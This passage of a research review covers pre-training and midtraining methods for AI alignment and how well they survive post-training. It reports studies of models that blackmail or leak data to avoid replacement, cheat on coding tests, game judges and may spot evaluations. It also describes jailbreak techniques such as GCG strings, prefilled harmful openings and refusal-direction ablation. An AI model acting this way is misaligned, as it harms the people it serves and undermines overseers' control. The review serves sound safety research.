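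The win rates and factuality scores may be too high, because GPT-OSS-120B both judged outputs during training and graded the results. When the researchers trained for quality with their fine-tuned Llama judge instead, using 8 continuations per prefix, the win rate fell from 84.3% to 72.1%. The Llama judge may be worse, or the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B may have had an advantage because the same judge graded it. The safety result is more convincing on this point, since different models did the judging and grading.

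### How much the model's own text contributed

Fine-tuning on the rewritten text, with no judge and no text from the new model, raised the safety score from 76.9 to 86.5, about two thirds of the gain from the best version. But it hardly improved the quality of the writing, with a win rate of 52.7%. DPO on 16 of the model's own continuations, without the original text or a rewrite, reached a safety score of 88.9 and a win rate of 71.1%.

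The researchers saw a similar pattern when they trained the model from scratch, comparing its writing with that of the original, fully pre-trained Llama model. In these runs, they used one continuation per prefix and trained the model to predict each next token of the better candidate.

| Training from scratch | Win rate, ordinary prefixes | Win rate, unsafe prefixes | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1.3 | 2.4 | 85.2 |
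| Rewrites | 1.6 | 2.4 | 96.7 |
| Better of original text and rewrite | 5.3 | 25.8 | 96.4 |
| Better of the model's own text and rewrite | 32.4 | 12.1 | 97.5 |

Using the model's own text added less than a point to the safety score that the rewrites achieved alone. It greatly improved continuations of ordinary text, but the version that never used the model's own text did better on unsafe prefixes.

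A model can also score well on safety partly because it is incompetent. The model trained from scratch on the original text lost nearly every comparison with the fully trained Llama, yet scored higher on safety, at 85.2 against 76.9. In another run, a model trained on its own single continuations without a judge began producing meaningless strings of words and symbols, and scored 99.5 on safety.

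Tan and colleagues argue that their method does more than copy a larger model, because the 1.4-billion-parameter model was safer than the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 71.0. But they built the safety judge from the post-trained version of that Llama model, which had already learned from human preferences, so the comparison doesn't rule out copying.

The experiment is also weak evidence about timing. The runs that began with a finished base model were a form of late feedback, given on web text instead of users' prompts. The runs from scratch did start early, but they were short. If they used the same batch size of 256, their 21,000 steps would cover only about 690 million tokens of continuations. All the comparisons are with next-token training. A test of early against late feedback would need a comparison with a model that had standard pre-training and then the same amount of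 on-policy feedback.

In a later part of the same paper, the model also learns to judge its own writing. After each continuation, it writes a short assessment and a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", and it learns to imitate the judge's assessments. This raised the safety score from 91.1 to 94.6, and to 98.2 when the model wrote eight continuations and chose one using its own verdicts. The training examples had to include equal numbers of safe and unsafe continuations, because otherwise the model learned to call almost everything safe as its writing became safer.

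### The added computation

Tan and colleagues concede that their method is slower than next-token prediction, especially when the model writes its own continuations, but they don't say how much extra computation it needs. Their settings suggest the amount is large. The quality run used 2,000 steps of 256 prefixes, with about 66 million tokens of original continuations. The model had to write 16 continuations for every prefix, about a billion tokens in all, before it could learn from them. Comparing every pair of the 16 takes 120 judgements per prefix, or about 61 million in total.

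Some of this computation is hard to avoid. Performance generally improved with more continuations, and the quality win rate rose from 69.9% with 2 to 86.3% with 16. The researchers stopped at 16 because of the computation required. With 8 continuations, comparing each one with a single reference text instead of with all the others lowered the win rate from 84.3% to 72.1%. A smaller judge does help. The fine-tuned Llama judge could run on the same machine as the model being trained, while GPT-OSS-120B needed separate machines and slowed training.

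The researchers' defence is that developers may run out of new text before they run out of computing power, in which case it could be worth using more computation on each document to make pre-training more data-efficient.

### Reinforcement learning without human judgement

Other researchers have brought reinforcement learning into pre-training with no human feedback at all. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reasons about what comes next in a document and earns a reward if its prediction matches the actual next token. *RLP* (2025) rewards the reasoning by how much it helps:

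reward = log p(next token | context, reasoning) − log p(next token | context)

If the reasoning raises the probability of the correct token from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. People wrote the documents, but nobody has judged whether a model should write like them. When the next word in a forum post is an insult, both methods reward the model for predicting it, whereas a safety judge would penalize the model for writing it. These rewards are harder to exploit than a judge's scores, which a model can raise through flattery, because the model can't change which word comes next in a document.

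Tan and colleagues also tested a method closer to these two, which they call thinking mid-training. A larger model inserts reasoning into ordinary documents, and the new model first learns to imitate this reasoning. The new model then writes its own reasoning and a continuation, and an AI judge gives a reward of 1 if the continuation is close enough to the original text and 0 otherwise. The judge checks for a match, not for what people prefer.

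They applied this to Llama 3 8B and followed it with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The model averaged 38% on five reasoning benchmarks, compared with 12% when it had the same reinforcement learning without midtraining and 16% when the midtraining used a similar amount of ordinary text. Most of the improvement came from imitating the larger model's reasoning, which raised the average to 35%. The extra reinforcement learning stage added the rest.

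## Whether early feedback survives post-training

After pre-training, developers train a model further on example answers and with growing amounts of reinforcement learning. Supporters of early feedback expect it to leave a lasting disposition that guides the model in situations later training did not cover. Sceptics expect heavy post-training to remove that disposition. Tice and colleagues found that much of the benefit of pre-training on documents about well-behaved AI lasted through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but they did not test the long reinforcement learning on reasoning that large developers now use.

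Much of the argument that early feedback survives post-training is indirect. The inference is that because late safety training is easy to undo, whatever a model learned earlier must be more durable.

### Drifting back towards pre-training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call the tendency to revert elasticity. Their theory treats a language model as a compressor. A model that gives the next token a probability p can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so learning to predict text is the same as learning to compress it. A model of limited size has to share its capacity between the pre-training text and the much smaller alignment data, and a little further training on something else makes it worse at both. Under the theory's assumptions, and up to a constant factor,

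decline on the alignment data = k × decline on the pre-training data, where k = pre-training data ÷ alignment data

Going by the token counts for Olmo 3 7B, k would be about 130.

The derivation assumes that the model learns all the data together, so it ignores the order of training. This limits how far it can support the case for early feedback. If volume matters most, the theory favours conditional training, which can mark a whole corpus, over adding documents that make up 1% of the corpus.

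Ji and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment. To measure resistance, they fine-tuned Llama base models on a dataset and saved three checkpoints along the way. They had the checkpoints answer new prompts, then trained them on each other's answers. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from 0.0002 (0.1719 against 0.1721) to about 0.1 (0.2268 against 0.3229). The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, which may differ between checkpoints, so it isn't a pure measure of resistance.

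To measure rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples (safe answers or positive film reviews), then on between 100 and 2,000 bad ones. Models trained on more good examples scored higher before the bad examples and lower after them. Scores fell quickly and then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the models returning to near their pre-trained behaviour. The fall was steeper in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pre-training.

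The bad examples, however, trained the models directly towards unsafe or negative text. Losing the good behaviour quickly under this training shows that it was fragile, but doesn't clearly show that pre-training pulled the models back. None of the experiments put the good behaviour into pre-training to see whether it would hold up better. Ji and colleagues say that cost kept them from testing elasticity across all of pre-training and alignment.

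Later work has applied the theory more than tested it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that fine-tuning examples trigger more reversion when their answers differ more from what the aligned model would have predicted. If so, a developer could protect safety training partly by choosing later examples carefully, without changing pre-training.

### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

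A more concrete account of the fragility comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They took 330 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer, and compared an aligned model with its base model at every position in the answer. At position t the measure is

KL(π_aligned ‖ π_base), given the instruction and the first t − 1 tokens of the harmful answer

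The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards for both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. Safety training had mostly changed how the models began their responses. Llama 2's chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96% of the harmful instructions.

The first few words of an answer largely determine whether it is harmful. The Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rate to 2.1%, because its training data included enough refusals for it to continue one. When aligned models were given the first few tokens of a harmful answer, they went from almost never completing it to doing so more than half the time. Fine-tuning the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six update steps,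 and the largest changes were again in the opening tokens.

Qi and colleagues' explanation applies to RLHF in particular. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so the reward model has almost no harmful continuations to penalise.

This helps the case for early feedback, since it suggests that pre-trained behaviour survives nearly intact behind the refusal. But the remedy Qi and colleagues tested was in post-training. They added examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, which extended the effect deeper into the answer and often made the model harder to attack. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also deepens the effect through late training, by presenting safety examples in stages. It reports that suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens was 2.7 times as strong as under standard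 DPO. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that aligned models still represent harmfulness deep into a harmful answer. When the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn is inserted partway through, the model's activations there distinguish harmful from harmless text very clearly. Together, these results make shallow safety training look more like a flaw in the usual method than a limit on what late training can do.

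### OpenAI's test with reasoning training

The most direct test of whether the effects of early documents survive modern post-training is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026. Its lead author, Tomek Korbak, had proposed pretraining with human feedback three years earlier. The team made three versions of a pre-trained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about AI behaving well (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of documents about AI behaving badly. The third version skipped this stage.

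All three models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or masked the effect of the documents. Afterwards, the models scored about equally well on science and programming tests.

On Tice and colleagues' own multiple-choice questions, the model trained on documents about good behaviour did best and the one trained on documents about bad behaviour did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, though, and all three models chose the good action much more often. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents.

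The order did not hold on seven evaluations of chat behaviour. They included compliance with OpenAI's written standard for its models, deception in real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tend to provoke it, and a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The two sets of documents led to similar scores on five of the seven. The good documents gave better results on blackmail, and the bad documents did so on a test of concern for human well-being that involves difficult trade-offs in fields such as health and law. On all seven, both versions scored at least as well as the model with no documents, and on those two they scored substantially better.

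In some agentic tests, the model worked on a task where it could secretly break rules. In others, it faced programming problems that it could pass only by cheating. The model with the good documents did best on some tests and worst on one that involved checking long documents. On average, the three models did not differ significantly.

OpenAI's researchers say they have no good explanation for why bad documents sometimes helped more. They suggest that any documents about alignment failures may make those failures more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour from fewer examples during reinforcement learning. This resembles the 4chan result, but it is hard to reconcile with the experiment's design, because the reinforcement learning rewarded correct mathematics and code and included no safety training. Scores on nearly all the chat evaluations did rise during that training, though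 the experiment doesn't show why. The researchers also raise the less welcome possibility that models which have read a great deal about AI misbehaviour get better at recognising when someone is testing them.

The baseline model didn't go through the extra stage, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training on text about AI from the effect of training on 340 million more tokens of any text. Each version also had only one run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

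### Model spec midtraining

Two months later, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and its fellows programme, reported a much larger effect in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They also trained models on synthetic documents between pre-training and fine-tuning, but these documents discussed a "model spec", a written standard for how the model should behave and why. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of that behaviour.

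The method is meant for cases where examples alone are ambiguous. In a toy experiment, the researchers first trained one Llama 3.1 8B model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both models on the same statements of those preferences. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

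For a more serious test, the researchers used scenarios in which a model works as a company's email agent, learns from the emails that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. Their spec addressed the motives behind such behaviour, explaining how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drawing on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single chat exchanges without tools or emails.

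The documents followed by fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, fine-tuning on examples that included written-out reasoning left the rates at 48% and 14%. The documents alone also reduced the rates much less than the combination did.

The content of the spec mattered too. Models trained on bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful act. On Qwen2.5, explaining the values behind each rule cut the rate of this from 20% to 2%. Expanding the rules into detailed sub-rules, with the same total length as the explained version, cut it only to 12%.

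The researchers then kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to do as well as models that weren't, though this comparison doesn't count the training on the documents themselves. But with enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached a rate near zero without any documents. The researchers acknowledge that their method may therefore add little to heavy reasoning training, and that only harder tests would show whether it does.

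### Why the two results differ

| | OpenAI | Li, Wichers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Stories, articles and papers about AI systems in specific situations | Discussions of a written standard and its reasons |
| Amount | About 340 million tokens | 41 million tokens in the test of scaling |
| Later training | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning | Fine-tuning on conversations that follow the standard |
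| Tests | Multiple-choice questions, varied chat behaviour, scheming, cheating at code | Agents that face replacement |
| Effect | Clear near the documents, none on average in agentic tests | Harmful actions fell by about nine tenths |

The amount of text can't explain the difference by itself, since the experiment that used more text found a smaller effect. Differences in later training are a more likely explanation. OpenAI trained its models on documents without following them with examples of good behaviour, much like the documents-only condition that also did poorly in the model spec experiments. If documents mainly affect what a model learns from later examples, a test without such examples would miss most of the benefit. The model spec experiments also didn't use reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether their effect would have survived the reinforcement learning OpenAI used.

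The type of document may also matter. Tice and colleagues' documents explain why an AI rejected the bad option, but each covers one situation, whereas a spec gives principles that apply to many.

The choice of tests could explain much of the difference between the two teams' results. The spec and the tests used with it were both about self-preservation. OpenAI tested a much wider range of behaviour, but one of its tests was a version of the same blackmail scenario, taken from earlier Anthropic research. On that test, the good documents helped compared with both the bad documents and no documents, so the two teams' results point in the same direction on the kind of behaviour they both measured.

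To separate these explanations, researchers could train a model on spec documents and matching examples, then apply OpenAI's reasoning training and run both sets of tests. Neither team has reported such an experiment.

### Teaching reasons

Some of the missing evidence comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from blackmailing people in tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, so when the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what pre-training had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that a scaled-down run of post-training on alignment data lowered the rate of misbehaviour only slightly before levelling off. Supporters of early feedback would predict this pattern, but it reflects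 a gap in the post-training data as much as the strength of pre-training.

The researchers first tried to close the gap with better fine-tuning. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted a temptation much like those in the tests. The rate of harmful actions fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also had the AI reason about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A different dataset, in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, used only 3 million tokens, a small fraction of the text, and worked about as well as the best version of the transcripts. This result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's written standard for the model), the rate was 19%.

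They also tried to change what the base model expects of AI by training it on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI behaving admirably, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In an earlier experiment, stories alone had reduced misbehaviour after fine-tuning on generic chat. That result weakens the idea that documents work only when later examples demonstrate the same principles, and it makes OpenAI's choice of tests and its reasoning training more likely explanations.

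The advice dataset had about a hundredth as much text as the largest document collections, which had more than 300 million tokens. The starting points and tests were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they give no reason to think a lesson has to come early to carry over to new situations.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the documents' effect would last by putting four versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three were trained on the constitution documents and then on generic fine-tuning data, examples of harmlessness, or questions about the model's values, respectively. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage throughout, and the researchers say that the documents and the reinforcement learning strengthened each other's effects.

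This is the best evidence that the effects of early documents can survive reinforcement learning, but the training environments were chosen to teach harmlessness, so the rewards pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's rewards were unrelated to harmlessness, and a commercial model gets a lot of that kind of training. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

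### When later training points the other way

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, written mostly by researchers at Arcadia Impact, tests what happens when the later data conflicts with the documents. The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can pick the cheapest crew or follow a charter for sharing the work fairly, which contains nothing about cost. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice.

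When the charter later conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that chose the cheapest crew over the charter, and repeated the fine-tuning. The model then followed the charter 13% of the time. Its answers still showed knowledge of the charter and supported it about as often as before, so someone who only chatted with the model would not have noticed the change.

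A model that had read about clerks who maximise profit went from choosing the cheapest crew 92% of the time to 46% after the opposite replacement, so the weakness was not specific to the charter. The few contrary examples may have had so much influence because only they distinguished between the two rules, while the other 98% favoured neither. Real post-training data would rarely be so evenly balanced, but it could easily contain a small share of examples that reward the wrong thing.

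The later training method also mattered. In a Gemma model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same kind of task. When the model reasoned before answering, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. This resembles OpenAI's finding, in a setting where the documents and tests cover exactly the same rules.

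Documents also made up only partly for examples missing from fine-tuning. Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared in the documents but never in fine-tuning. The documents raised compliance with these two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM and from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The gain was smaller when the documents described the clauses without showing anyone follow them. Most of these results come from a single training run in an artificial setting, and the researchers expect that large developers have better methods.

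### What developers say they do

Anthropic has publicly described the most extensive use of this approach. Kutasov and colleagues say that the company aligns Claude with constitution documents, high-quality fine-tuning examples and varied reinforcement learning, and that it has applied the techniques in their paper to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic also changed many other parts of those models' training, so their improvement can't be credited to the documents alone.

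OpenAI has said less about its methods. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, attributes the model's better alignment to changes "spanning the composition of our pre-training data to our grading during reinforcement learning". In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The overview doesn't specify what changed in the pre-training data or how much of the improvement it accounts for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* mentions filtering for quality and safety before training, which most large developers do in some form. OpenAI evidently still thinks the data is worth adjusting for alignment, despite its own researchers' negative result. That result concerned one kind of document, and the researchers had said they remained hopeful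 about others.

Claude Opus 4.5 took no harmful actions in Anthropic's tests of agentic misalignment. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this result applies only to the scenarios tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since described four more failures in frontier models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

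## Whether feedback must start at the first token, and whether its benefit grows with scale

A developer who wants early feedback still has to decide how early. Annotating a corpus from the first token requires choosing a standard before the most expensive part of training, whereas documents added in the last few per cent can be changed and tried again with little compute. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from documents added at the very end. Other experiments from 2026 deliberately varied the timing, and one found a large advantage to starting at the beginning.

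### Starting after a fifth of training

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, reused the rephrased web pages, refusals, moral education and harm tag from Safety Pretraining, which several of them had helped to develop. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and varied when they introduced these materials. One model trained on them from the start. Two others trained only on text scored as safe until 20% or 60% of the way through, when the materials were added. Throughout training, a fourth used only text scored as safe.

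The researchers then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests under ordinary sampling and under Safe Beam Search. In ordinary sampling, the model draws each token from its ten most likely candidates. Safe Beam Search uses the harm tag to steer generation.

With ordinary sampling, the models given the materials after 20% or 60% of training were generally the safest, both as base models and after fine-tuning on conversations and refusals. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, which agrees with the earlier finding that filtering alone can backfire. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model given the materials from about 20% of training did best. With Safe Beam Search, the model given the materials from the first token was the safest at all three stages.

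Sam and colleagues suggest that safety material introduced too early competes with learning the basics of language, so the model picks up shallow rules. The tag, by contrast, may need to be introduced early, because steering works only if the model can reliably tell which text should be tagged. Results from a simple classifier support early tagging, since it separated safe from harmful text in the model's activations most cleanly when the tags had been there from the start.

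Neither explanation accounts for the results under attack. The researchers used an algorithm called GCG to find strings of characters that make a particular model comply with a harmful request when added to it. With Safe Beam Search, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted these strings much better than the one that started at 0%, although that model had been the safest on plain requests. With ordinary sampling, timing made no noticeable difference to how well the models resisted.

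Early safety material did not seem to reduce the models' abilities. The table shows their average accuracy on seven benchmarks and their accuracy on the one where they differed most, a test of factual recall called TriviaQA.

| When the safety materials came in | Average accuracy | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| After 20% of training | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| After 60% of training | 35.6% | 5.8% |
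| Never (safe text only) | 36.1% | 6.0% |

More than half of the gap between the first and third rows comes from TriviaQA, possibly because the filtered text leaves out facts and the rephrased pages put some of them back.

None of the four models began with unfiltered text. The "delay" was a period of training on strictly filtered text, and that filtering already applies a human standard from the first token. The results therefore don't show that a developer can train on unfiltered web text for 60% of a run and add safety later. Models with an earlier start also trained on more of the safety material, so the amount could explain differences that seem to come from timing. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount, which fairly answers the simplest version of this objection. But the error bars on the safety results cover only repeated sampling from the same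 model, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

### A persona in the pre-training text

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues make the most ambitious claim for starting at the first token in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). They define a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across everything one speaker writes. A base model learns to imitate many speakers, and the researchers adopt the view that post-training assembles the assistant from pieces of them. They wanted to add a speaker to the corpus, with values they had chosen, whom post-training could then turn into the assistant.

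They began with a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and power. The classifier from Safety Pretraining scored about 500 million documents from 0 (safe) to 5. The researchers selected every document that scored 3 or more, plus a random sample of the rest with the same total number of tokens. This gave 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the corpus. A language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, then read each selected document up to a random point and wrote a short first-person comment on how the passage bore on the constitution, citing articles where they applied. These comments, which the researchers call reflections, average 53 tokens each and total 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of the training text.

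A special marker precedes each reflection and later opens the assistant's turn in post-training. The model learns to predict both the document and the reflection. Unlike the labels in conditional training, a reflection does not affect how the model predicts the document text that follows it. Harmful pages stay in the corpus word for word, and the model also learns how the future assistant should evaluate them.

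Writing the reflections in the first person mattered. In smaller trial runs, models trained on third-person comments or plain summaries of the documents did little better on questions about the constitution than a model trained without reflections. Annotating only the harmful documents, or only the harmless ones, also weakened the effect.

Writing the reflections took about 13,000 GPU-hours, twice the 6,300 needed to pre-train one of the 3-billion-parameter models. That ratio would fall for larger models, because a model ten times as large trained on the same text would need roughly ten times as much computation for training but no more for writing the reflections.

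### The same reflections, early and late

The main experiment used 3-billion-parameter models and 500 billion tokens. One model had ordinary pre-training, and a second had the same text but learned nothing from the harmful documents. A third trained on reflections from the first token. A fourth started from the ordinary model as it stood before the last tenth of training, when the learning rate falls to zero. It then learned the same reflections in a final stage, with the annotated documents serving only as context. A fifth trained on reflections throughout and again at the end. All five then received the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations.

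The early and late models learned from the same reflections, so this is a much better test of timing than the 2023 experiment by Korbak and colleagues, in which the shortest late run had a tenth as much labelled text. The remaining mismatch is that the late stage ran for about 73,000 steps, nearly three times as long as the stage it replaced, because each annotated document took up its own training sequence, padded with blanks.

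The researchers tested the models in three ways. The first test has 678 scenarios, each with four possible actions, and the model must choose the one that fits the constitution without seeing the constitution. The second uses moral dilemmas that training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The third uses eight collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests.

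On the constitution and the dilemmas, the two models with reflections from the first token did best. They also ranked truthfulness and justice first, while the other models ranked learning and creativity first. The late model followed the constitution less faithfully and did no better on the dilemmas than the model with ordinary pre-training. The extra-long late stage probably didn't cause this, since the model with reflections at both times went through the same stage and did well.

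Against jailbreaks, however, the late model did at least as well as the early one, and all the models with reflections did better than the two without. The researchers suspect that recent practice strengthens the refusals that post-training teaches. A developer who cares mainly about jailbreaks would have no reason to annotate the whole corpus.

For the constitution and the dilemmas, the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the options instead of having it write out its choice, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. This is a reasonable way to measure preferences, but it doesn't directly show how a model acts.

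### Persona binding

Early reflections helped on the dilemmas mainly when post-training matched them. In the standard fine-tuning conversations, the model that wrote the reflections also wrote the answers, in the persona's voice. When the researchers kept the users' prompts but restored the original answers from public datasets, most of the early model's advantage on the dilemmas disappeared. They call the link between the pre-trained persona and the assistant persona binding. The benefit of matching came almost entirely from the style and content of the answers, and sharing the special marker between the two stages had little effect. The late model gained no more from the matching answers than the ordinary model did, so its reflections seem to have left little for post-training to build on, at least on this test.

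The researchers tested whether the assistant could use something it had learned only in pre-training. They removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the model prompts that called for that article. Averaged over five articles, the early model still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, while the ordinary model never did. The result shows that pre-training can influence the assistant other than through the fine-tuning examples, though citing an article isn't the same as acting on it.

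More safety training didn't close the gap in values. The early models stayed ahead on the constitution and the dilemmas at every share of safety examples tested in fine-tuning, from 0% to 60%. Resistance to jailbreaks improved sharply with the first few safety examples and only slightly beyond a 5% share.

The early models' values also held up better than their refusals. When the researchers removed the direction in the activations that corresponds to refusing, every model became vulnerable to jailbreaks, and the models with reflections lost the most resistance. The early models' values worsened too, but remained better than those of the other models. Fine-tuning on 60,000 chemistry examples had a similar effect, raising the success rate of direct jailbreaks from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Early reflections gave no clear protection against these jailbreaks, though the early models kept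 their lead on values. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data helped more than early training had, bringing the jailbreak rate back to about 2% for every model.

Nobody has tested whether persona binding survives reinforcement learning, which Minder and colleagues list as an open problem.

### Why two scales don't make a scaling law

Minder and colleagues also ran the experiment with 1.7-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens. The table shows how far the early model led the late one at each scale.

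| Test | 1.7B parameters, 100B tokens | 3B parameters, 500B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen dilemmas | about 4 points | about 19 points |
| Constitution, harder questions | about 7 points | about 14 points |
| Constitution, all questions | ahead | ahead by a similar amount |
| Jailbreaks | level or slightly behind | level or slightly behind |

The researchers conclude that the advantage of starting feedback early grows with the pre-training budget, so small experiments may understate it. This finding favors early feedback but does not establish a scaling law.

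Too much changed between the two experiments to say what widened the gap. The larger models had 1.8 times as many parameters, a different architecture, and 5 times as many training tokens. Their training data also included reflections on 51.4 million documents, compared with 10 million for the smaller models. Larger models might benefit more from the same reflections, or models of any size might do better with five times as many.

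Two measurements also can't determine the shape of a curve. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rose by a factor of about 8.8 between them. Three curves that pass exactly through the measured gaps of 4 and 19 points give different predictions if computation rises by the same factor again. A power law predicts a gap of 90 points, which is barely possible on a test scored out of 100. A straight line against the logarithm of computation predicts 34, and a curve that levels off might predict 20.

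The growth may also reflect the test as much as the feedback. At the smaller scale, all the versions did about equally well on the dilemmas and had much the same priorities. A model that can't follow a dilemma will choose more or less at random, regardless of the values it has absorbed, so a gap could appear simply because the larger models understood the questions. In that case, the gap should stop growing once models understand them well. The researchers acknowledge that their results come from one configuration and one random seed, and that nobody knows whether the pattern continues at the scale of commercial models.

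To settle whether the benefit grows with scale, researchers would need to train at least three model sizes on the same text, train one size on several amounts of text, and repeat some runs to measure chance variation. They have come closer to doing this with text unrelated to values.

### When specialised text should enter pre-training

In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, asked when in training a developer should use a small collection of specialised text. Their collections covered chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs, with about 300 million tokens each. Developers face the same choice of timing with human feedback, though none of this text is feedback.

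They pre-trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, with between 0% and 5% of the text coming from one collection. At 5%, the model trained on the collection about 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the same collection until the model's loss on held-out text stopped falling. This keeps the comparison fair, because a model pre-trained without the collection could still train on it as many times as was useful.

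Early exposure lowered the final loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. Loss falls slowly with more data, so even small reductions can equal a large saving in tokens. A model with early exposure matched the best result of ordinary pre-training with 1.75 times fewer pre-training tokens for music, 1.56 times fewer for proofs and 1.40 times fewer for chemistry. It also forgot less general knowledge during fine-tuning. Replaying general text during fine-tuning, a common way to prevent forgetting, helped the ordinary model, but it still did much worse than the model with early exposure.

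The benefit of mixing the music collection into general text grew steadily as models went from 300 million to 3 billion parameters, with the same collection and the same amounts of pre-training at each size. The persona experiments lack this kind of controlled comparison. Baek and colleagues think that larger models memorise a small collection more readily when they are fine-tuned on it alone, and that mixing it into general text protects against this.

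The size of the collection also mattered. With only 30 million tokens of music and a long pre-training run, early exposure stopped helping and could do harm. Adding the collection in the last 20 billion tokens, at 1% of the mix, worked better. This schedule repeats the collection about seven times, the same as using 0.1% throughout the run, so the number of repetitions doesn't fully explain why later was better. With 3 million tokens, even the late addition led to overfitting.

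Human feedback often comes in similarly small amounts. The 1,000 examples in LIMA had about 750,000 tokens, far below the amount that benefited from early use here. The synthetic documents and reflections in the alignment experiments run to hundreds of millions or billions of tokens, enough to spread through a corpus. If the pattern carries over, developers should save examples written by people for the end, and only material written by models to a human standard could go in from the start.

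Baek and colleagues also fitted a formula to their runs. For T pre-training tokens, the loss on held-out specialised text is

L = A·T^b + C + G·T^g

The first two terms give the loss on the specialised text the model trained on. The exponent b is negative, so this loss keeps falling. The last term is the gap in loss between training text and held-out text. Its exponent g is positive but less than 1 for the mixes tested, so overfitting grows at a slowing rate. All of these quantities except A depend on the share of specialised text in the mix.

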